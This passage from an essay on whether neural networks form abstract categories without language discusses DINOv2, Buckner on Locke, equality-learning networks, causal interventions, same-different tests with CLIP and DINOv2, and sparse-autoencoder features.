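Relatedness in meaning made no difference. If DINOv2's space had contained categories that go beyond appearance, pairs in the same category should have been easier to learn even when they looked different. Accuracy for distant pairs was much higher than in the first experiment, perhaps because fewer similar things had competing names. Vera attributes the smaller effect to a narrower range of distances.

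These results do not meet the third test, membership despite differing appearance. A program that learned one word for frogs and ships would recognise a new frog by its resemblance to other frogs, and a new ship by its resemblance to other ships. The word would join two perceptual groups, much as a shared choice joined colours and lines for the pigeons. Because DINOv2's weights stayed fixed, the experiment could not show whether learning a word changes how a network represents images, as it may change how infants see things.

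Vera also tested whether a program could reject images to which none of its words applied. The program had to refuse to name an image if the image's similarity to every word fell below a cut-off. With the best cut-off, it rejected all the images that it should have, but also 30 per cent of those that it should have named. DINOv2 supplied the similarities, but the cut-off determined which images the program rejected.

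### Buckner on Locke's abstraction

In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that layered image networks not only record resemblances but also show how abstraction can work. Locke thought that people form a general idea by leaving out what is peculiar to individuals such as Peter or James and keeping what they have in common. He described the general idea of a triangle as "all and none" of the particular kinds, and Berkeley objected that nobody could form such an idea.

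Buckner's examples are convolutional networks, in which early layers detect simple features at every position in an image. Suppose a detector for vertical edges gives 0, 0, 7 and 0 at four neighbouring positions. Pooling, the next step, might keep only the largest value, 7. If the edge moves one place to the left, the detector gives 0, 7, 0 and 0, and the result is still 7. The network has discarded the edge's exact position but kept the fact that there is an edge. Later layers repeat the process, combining edges into shapes and parts. By the last layers, two pictures of a chair from different angles can have similar representations even though their pixels differ greatly.

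Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. It can also run in reverse, as when a network generates a particular picture from an abstract representation. This offers a reply to Berkeley. A general representation of triangles can be a region in a transformed space, from which the system can produce any particular kind of triangle, so it doesn't have to be a picture of an impossible triangle.

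Self-supervised training strengthens part of this argument. The networks Buckner discussed had mostly learned from category names, which indicated which differences to ignore. Training on two views needs no names, because the network learns to ignore whatever the program changes between the views. This training also seems to make pooling less important. Orhan and Lake found that most of their transformers, which have no convolutional layers, learned about as well from the children's video as a convolutional network did.

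Gauker objected that theories of abstraction do not explain which details a mind should ignore. Engineers decide this for these networks by choosing how to alter the training images. Recolouring the images, for example, helps a network group cars but would make it worse at telling ripe fruit from unripe. Animals may get similar training when they see the same object from changing angles and in changing light. Orhan and Lake note that eye movements somewhat resemble random cropping, but it is still uncertain whether the brain learns this way.

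Gauker's distinction also suggests a reply to Buckner. Each layer can move pictures of chairs closer together and farther from pictures of tables, but the result is still a similarity space. As with the six cards, the distances do not determine where the border is, or whether a stool counts as a chair. Buckner could answer that Locke's problem was how to represent what many particulars share, and that a network can do this without a border. That seems right, but it means a network could abstract in Locke's sense and still lack a category in Gauker's sense.

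DINO's slots come closer to categories with borders, because training pushes the network to assign a large share of each view to one slot or a few. The slots have no names, so the network divides the images without words. But the shares always add up to 1, even for an image unlike any in the training set, so every image is assigned to at least one slot, just as the nearest-centre rule assigned every card to a group.

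## Tests of abstraction inside neural networks

DINO's slots and the clusters in image networks show how a network arranges pictures, but not whether a state inside the network represents a general feature or whether the network uses that state to reach its answers. Researchers can test both because they can read every number inside a network and change any of them while it runs, which no experimenter can do with a pigeon or an infant. Many of these tests concern sameness, because a pair of ducks and a pair of cups may have nothing in common except that the two items in each pair match.

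One common test is hierarchical equality. A network receives four items, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and has to decide whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two:

answer = "yes" if *w* = *x* and *y* = *z* are both true or both false, otherwise "no"

The task is a yes-or-no version of relational match-to-sample, in which the correct answer is "yes" when the objects in both pairs match or the objects in both pairs differ. Two ducks followed by two cups get a "yes", as do a duck and a cup followed by a shoe and a ball. Two ducks followed by a shoe and a ball get a "no".

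### Networks that learn equality

In 1999 and 2001, Gary Marcus and colleagues argued that, without built-in symbolic operations, standard networks could not learn equality in a way that extended to new items. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) traces the failures to how the experimenters had coded the items. Suppose each item has its own input unit, which is 1 when the item is present and 0 otherwise. If no shoe appears in training, the shoe unit is always 0, so training never adjusts the weights that lead out of it. Those weights keep their random starting values, which makes the network's answer unpredictable when it is tested on a pair of shoes.

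Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues coded each item as a random list of numbers instead, such as (0.3, −0.8, 0.5). Training then uses every position in the list and adjusts all the weights. They tested the networks only on lists that had never appeared in training. A small network needed more than 1,000 examples to judge single pairs almost perfectly. Hierarchical equality took more than 20,000 examples, and nearly 100,000 for a network with one layer fewer.

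Reusing earlier learning helped most. The researchers took a network trained on single pairs and applied it to the left pair, to the right pair, and then to the two internal states this produced. The combined network did better than chance with no training on hierarchical equality, and it was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. At first it tended to output "no" even when both pairs matched, perhaps because its internal states for two different matching pairs were not yet similar enough. The researchers had also connected the three copies by hand, so the network did not learn on its own to compare relations.

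The inputs contained no words, and the "yes" and "no" signals followed the experimenters' rule, as the pigeons' food did. The results therefore count against Premack's suggestion that only language enables a learner to match relations. But the amount of practice was closer to the baboons' 21,000 trials than to the eight trials four-year-olds need. Each item was also represented by exactly the same numbers every time, whereas a real duck rarely looks exactly the same twice.

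### Moving a state from one input to another

A network could answer correctly without comparing the two relations. Causal intervention can test the hypothesis that it first works out whether each pair matches. The following example is adapted from a network that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, built by hand. Each item is a single number. The first layer calculates the gap between the two numbers in each pair, and later layers combine the gaps:

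score = |left gap − right gap| − 0.99 × (left gap + right gap)

The answer is "yes" if the score is 0 or less. The experimenter runs the network on input B, copies B's left gap, and then runs the network on input A with that copy in place of A's own left gap.

| Input | Left gap | Right gap | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3, 7, 5, 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.04 | No |
| B: 2, 2, 1, 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.05 | No |
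| A with B's left gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

If the left gap stands for "left pair same", the network should now treat A as two matching pairs, and its answer does change to "yes". The copied state cannot have just transferred B's answer, because B's answer was "no".

In this network, the state for a matching pair is 0 whatever the items are. The state for a mixed pair shows both that the items differ and by how much.

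Trained networks rarely represent each step of a computation in its own unit. Suppose *left* and *right* are each 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a mixed one, and that one unit holds *left* + *right* while another holds *left* − *right*. An input with only its right pair matching gives 1 and −1, and an input with only its left pair matching gives 1 and 1. Copying the first unit from one input to the other changes nothing, and copying the second changes both relations. To change the left relation alone, the experimenter has to copy half the sum of the two units, which equals *left*.

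Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, wrote a program that searches for such combinations. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the combination, until swapping it between inputs has the effects the hypothesis predicts. The researchers score a hypothesis by the proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect. A score of 1 means that every swap has the same effect on the network as on the hypothesised procedure (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

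They applied the program to a small network that had learned hierarchical equality from random lists of numbers. These are the best scores for its first layer, where guessing would give about 0.5:

| What the state is supposed to hold | Best score |
|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 |
| Which item comes first | 0.52 |

### Taking the state apart

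The network could also get these scores if the state for the left pair stored the two items themselves and the network compared them only later. Copying a state that stores "duck, duck" into another input would change the answer just as copying one that stores "same" would.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore searched the state for a part that stored only the first item. Suppose one input has two ducks on the left and another has two cups. If the state stores the items, copying the first cup over the first duck should produce a cup and a duck, and the answer should change. A state that stores only "same" has no separate item to copy. The best score for such a part was 0.51, no better than guessing, so the state apparently stored the relation but not the items.

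The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi". One state seemed to represent the relation between the two words, with a perfect score, but it could be split into a part for each word, with scores of up to 0.98. The state stored the pair of words rather than their relation, so a successful swap is weak evidence of abstraction until someone has also tried to split the state.

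The search can also find patterns that the network doesn't normally use. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran it on untrained networks, it failed on small ones, but in very large ones it found combinations that controlled the answers. This probably doesn't explain the trained network's perfect score, because that network had only 16 or 32 units per layer. However, the scores came from the same examples that the search had used, so they don't show how well the combination would work with other items.

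### When a swap explains what a network computes

Sutter and colleagues later proved, in 2025, that if researchers can use combinations of any complexity, they can match almost any network that performs a task to any procedure for that task. The network only has to be large enough and preserve most of the information between layers. Without a limit on the combinations, a perfect score therefore gives no reason to prefer one procedure to another.

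Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the problem with a circuit that computes whether the left pair matches and, in a separate step, the final answer. The circuit has no separate state for whether the right pair matches. An experimenter can still infer this from the other two values, because if the left pair matches and the answer is "yes", the right pair must match too. With elaborate enough changes to the circuit, the experimenter can even "set" whether the right pair matches and get the predicted answers.

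They accept that this circuit carries out the procedure in a minimal sense, because the match between the two lets an experimenter control the circuit. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict how a system will respond to untested inputs. If a child succeeds with pairs of shapes and faces because she works out the relation in each pair, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. If she fails even though she can tell the arrows apart, her internal state represented, at best, sameness among shapes and faces. This suggests identifying the corresponding state in a network with one kind of item, then testing it with a very different kind.

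Geiger, Harding and Icard also adopt three conditions for a state to represent a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The hand-built network in the example can meet the third condition. If the gaps are 1,000 and 1, neither pair matches, so the answer should be "yes". But the score is about 8, so the network answers "no", treating the pair with the small gap as if it matched. Davidson would require more, because nothing in the network registers the mistake.

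### Same and different in pictures

Image networks have to find the items before they can compare them. In early experiments, researchers trained convolutional networks to tell pictures of two identical squiggles from pictures of two different ones, and the networks failed with new squiggles. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) confirmed this failure in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* and found that vision transformers trained from scratch failed too. A transformer divides a picture into patches and can compare any two patches from the first layer on.

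Both types of network did much better if they had first learned from other images. The best was a transformer that had started as a caption-trained CLIP network. Tartaglini and colleagues trained copies of it on one of four sorts of item and tested them on all four, always with new items. The table shows the percentage correct, where guessing would give 50:

| Trained on | Squiggles | Written characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
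|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Written characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Every copy of the network was almost perfect on the kind of item it was trained on, but most failed on squiggles. Further tests showed why. Squiggles differ only in shape, while the coloured shapes also differ in colour and texture. The copy trained on coloured shapes called two objects "same" 89 per cent of the time when they had the same colour and texture but different shapes, compared with 2 per cent for the copy trained on the same shapes in plain grey. The two copies had learned different relations.

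The squiggle-trained network also got 80 to 90 per cent right on realistic pictures of three-dimensional objects, where two identical objects could differ in rotation and lighting. But these figures are medians from five training runs, and one run of the squiggle-trained network did much worse with unfamiliar kinds of item.

CLIP's success might depend on language. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that captions with phrases such as "two of" may have helped it distinguish matching objects from different ones. But CLIP also learned from 400 million images, compared with at most 14 million for the networks trained on ImageNet.

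### A state for sameness without captions

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) tested DINOv2, which learned without captions, alongside CLIP. They trained each network to decide whether two pairs of coloured shapes in a picture had the same relation. Both CLIP and DINOv2 got at least 97 per cent right on new pictures, so captions are not necessary for this ability.

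In both networks, the early layers mostly gathered information within each object, and the middle layers compared objects. Lepori and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read from the network's internal state whether a pair matched. This gave them one direction in the similarity space for "same" and another for "different". When they added the "different" direction to the state of a matching pair, CLIP responded as if the objects were different. When they added the "same" direction to a pair that already matched, CLIP's answers hardly changed.

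The intervention worked reliably only at the fifth layer. In later layers the classifier could still decode the relation, but changing it no longer reliably changed the network's answer. Decoding alone would not have shown that the network had stopped using the information in that form. DINOv2 gave similar results, but the other networks did not.

The training signal indicated only whether the two pairs had the same relation, not whether a particular pair matched. The researchers therefore had not taught DINOv2 a label for "same", whereas others had taught the chimpanzees a token. The network developed a state for sameness because comparing the pairs required one. This state is closer to Hochmann's separate symbol for the relation than to his repeated variable, because the same change works for pairs with different shapes and colours.

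The state depended somewhat on what the objects looked like. Lepori and colleagues replaced the internal states for two objects' colours or shapes with artificial ones that were either identical to or different from each other. CLIP could still compare them when they were sums of familiar states, and to some extent when they lay between familiar states, but it failed when they were random. Its ability to compare therefore extended beyond familiar objects, but not to arbitrary states. DINOv2 gave similar results.

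Training without captions was not enough by itself. The original DINO, an earlier network trained on less data, showed no clear sequence of stages in the task with two pairs. A network trained from scratch stayed at chance unless the researchers added two training signals, one to keep colour and shape separate and one to make it compare objects in stages. With both, it got 94 per cent right, and 77 per cent when familiar shapes appeared in colours they had not had in training. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of earlier training matters more than its type.

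*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that Puebla and Bowers (2022) found that convolutional networks did well on pictures like those in training but much worse on substantially different ones. It argues that these networks can learn the same-different relation through meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems so that it gets better at picking up what a new problem has in common with the old ones. If so, the earlier failures came partly from the networks' training and not only from their design. Pigeons similarly failed to transfer sameness to new pictures after training with a few, but succeeded after training with hundreds.

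### Sparse features

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance to look for sameness. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks a network's internal states into features without a list of what to look for. Like the small autoencoder that reproduced infants' looking times, it learns to copy its input, but it has many more hidden units than inputs, and its training penalises activity in them:

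error = sum of (output − input)² + penalty × sum of the hidden units' activity

Suppose an internal state is a pair of numbers, (3, 3), and three hidden units can each add some amount of a fixed direction: (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.71, 0.71). The first two units could reproduce the state with an activity of 3 each, or 6 in total. The third alone could reproduce it with an activity of about 4.2. The penalty is lower for the second solution, so training tends to produce units that are each active for some recurring pattern. Researchers call these patterns features, and name each one by looking at the inputs that activate its unit.

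A feature that is active for photographs of beagles might only detect brown fur. The feature would be more general if it were also active for dogs that look different, for barking, and for the word "dog" in several languages. Even then, researchers would need to change the feature's activity and check whether the network's answers change as predicted.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports evidence of this kind. Anthropic's researchers used a method related to sparse autoencoders to study how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Some features were specific to a language, but the features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with a feature for synonyms that they had found with an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of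 "small" in the language of the prompt. A single feature thus had the predicted effect across words that look and sound nothing alike, although the model still favoured English in some respects.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, studied more abstract categories. They asked 21 language models to list what came to mind for words such as "justice", and compared how often the models and people mentioned sensations, emotions, social matters or merely associated words. The highest correlation between a model and people was 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. When they asked the models to rate words directly on qualities such as emotion, the highest correlation with people rose to 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people.

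They also used sparse autoencoders to search Google's Gemma models for features that matched these categories. They found some, and strengthening a feature made the model list more properties of the matching kind. The models therefore contain information about these categories and can use it, but when answering freely they do not use it as people do.

These language models learned from words, so their generality isn't evidence that a network can generalize without language. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks can now combine ideas and extend patterns much as people do, and that this weakens the case that human minds must work with symbols. But they add that such networks typically learn from data produced by symbolic systems such as language.

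### The five tests on language-free networks

Researchers have run some version of most of the five tests on networks trained on images alone or on random lists of numbers.

| Test | Closest evidence from language-free networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new instances | DINOv2 and the networks trained on random lists judged new pairs | Passed |
| A border that holds when needs change | No direct test among the studies described here | Unknown |
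| Membership despite differing appearance | One state for sameness served pairs with different shapes and colours | Passed for sameness, not shown for kinds of thing |
| Recombination | Networks compared familiar shapes in new colours, and one applied equality to its own results | Partly passed |
| Use when the stimulus is absent | A network repeated an item after a different one had followed it | Partly passed |

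The stable colour borders that de Vries and colleagues found come closest to the second test, but their network had learned the names of objects. To run the test without names, researchers could train DINOv2 on blends between two kinds of object, first with equal penalties for both sorts of mistake and then with a much larger penalty for one. The larger penalty should change the network's answers, much as hunger makes an animal respond more readily. The test would be whether an internal state for the category still switched at the same blend. A classifier added on top of the network could not show this, because it would learn its own border.

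Success on the third test depends on the category. Vera found that DINOv2 gave no advantage to things related in meaning that looked different. A network that receives only images also cannot link a photograph of a dog with a bark. Sameness is a special case because the network can determine it from any picture with two objects.

For the fourth test, Lepori and colleagues trained several networks with each shape in only two colours and then tested them with other combinations. Networks that kept colour and shape more separate did better. This recombination of properties is much less than Camp requires, since it is prompted by a picture and the network does not produce the combinations itself.

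The evidence for the fifth test comes from another experiment by Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, who trained a network only on sequences in which the third item repeated the first, such as duck, cup, duck. Given a first item, the network had to produce a different item and then the first one again. It learned to do this with items that had never appeared in training, though it needed tens of thousands of examples. To produce the last item, it had to use the relation "same as the first" when the first item was no longer present. As with the monkeys, though, that item had appeared only a moment before.

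Putting a "same" state into a network processing a mixed pair makes the network act on sameness with no matching pair in the input. This does not meet the fifth test, because the experimenter supplied the state. The intervention shows what the state does once it is active, but not that the network can activate it by itself.

### Names that researchers supply

All these findings describe a network's states in the researchers' own words. Lepori and colleagues call a direction "same" because they found it with a classifier trained on that label. Chlapanis and colleagues searched for features that matched categories psychologists had already defined. A critic could object that the network contains only numbers, and that the general category comes from the person who named them.

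Causal interventions answer part of this objection. The name "which item comes first" failed for the network that learned hierarchical equality, so researchers cannot choose any name and expect their predictions to succeed. But a name can pass many tests and still be wrong. If researchers had tested Tartaglini's network only with coloured shapes that matched in every respect or in none, "same object" and "same colour and texture" would have fitted its answers equally well. Telling the two names apart requires objects with the same colour and texture but different shapes.

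A name is therefore a prediction about untested cases, and researchers can test it against the rival names they think of. They may not think of the right one, particularly if the network groups things by a feature people have no word for. An intervention could still show that such a feature affects the network's answers, but the researchers would have to describe it by listing examples. They would face the same difficulty that Herrnstein's group had in listing what all pictures of trees had in common.
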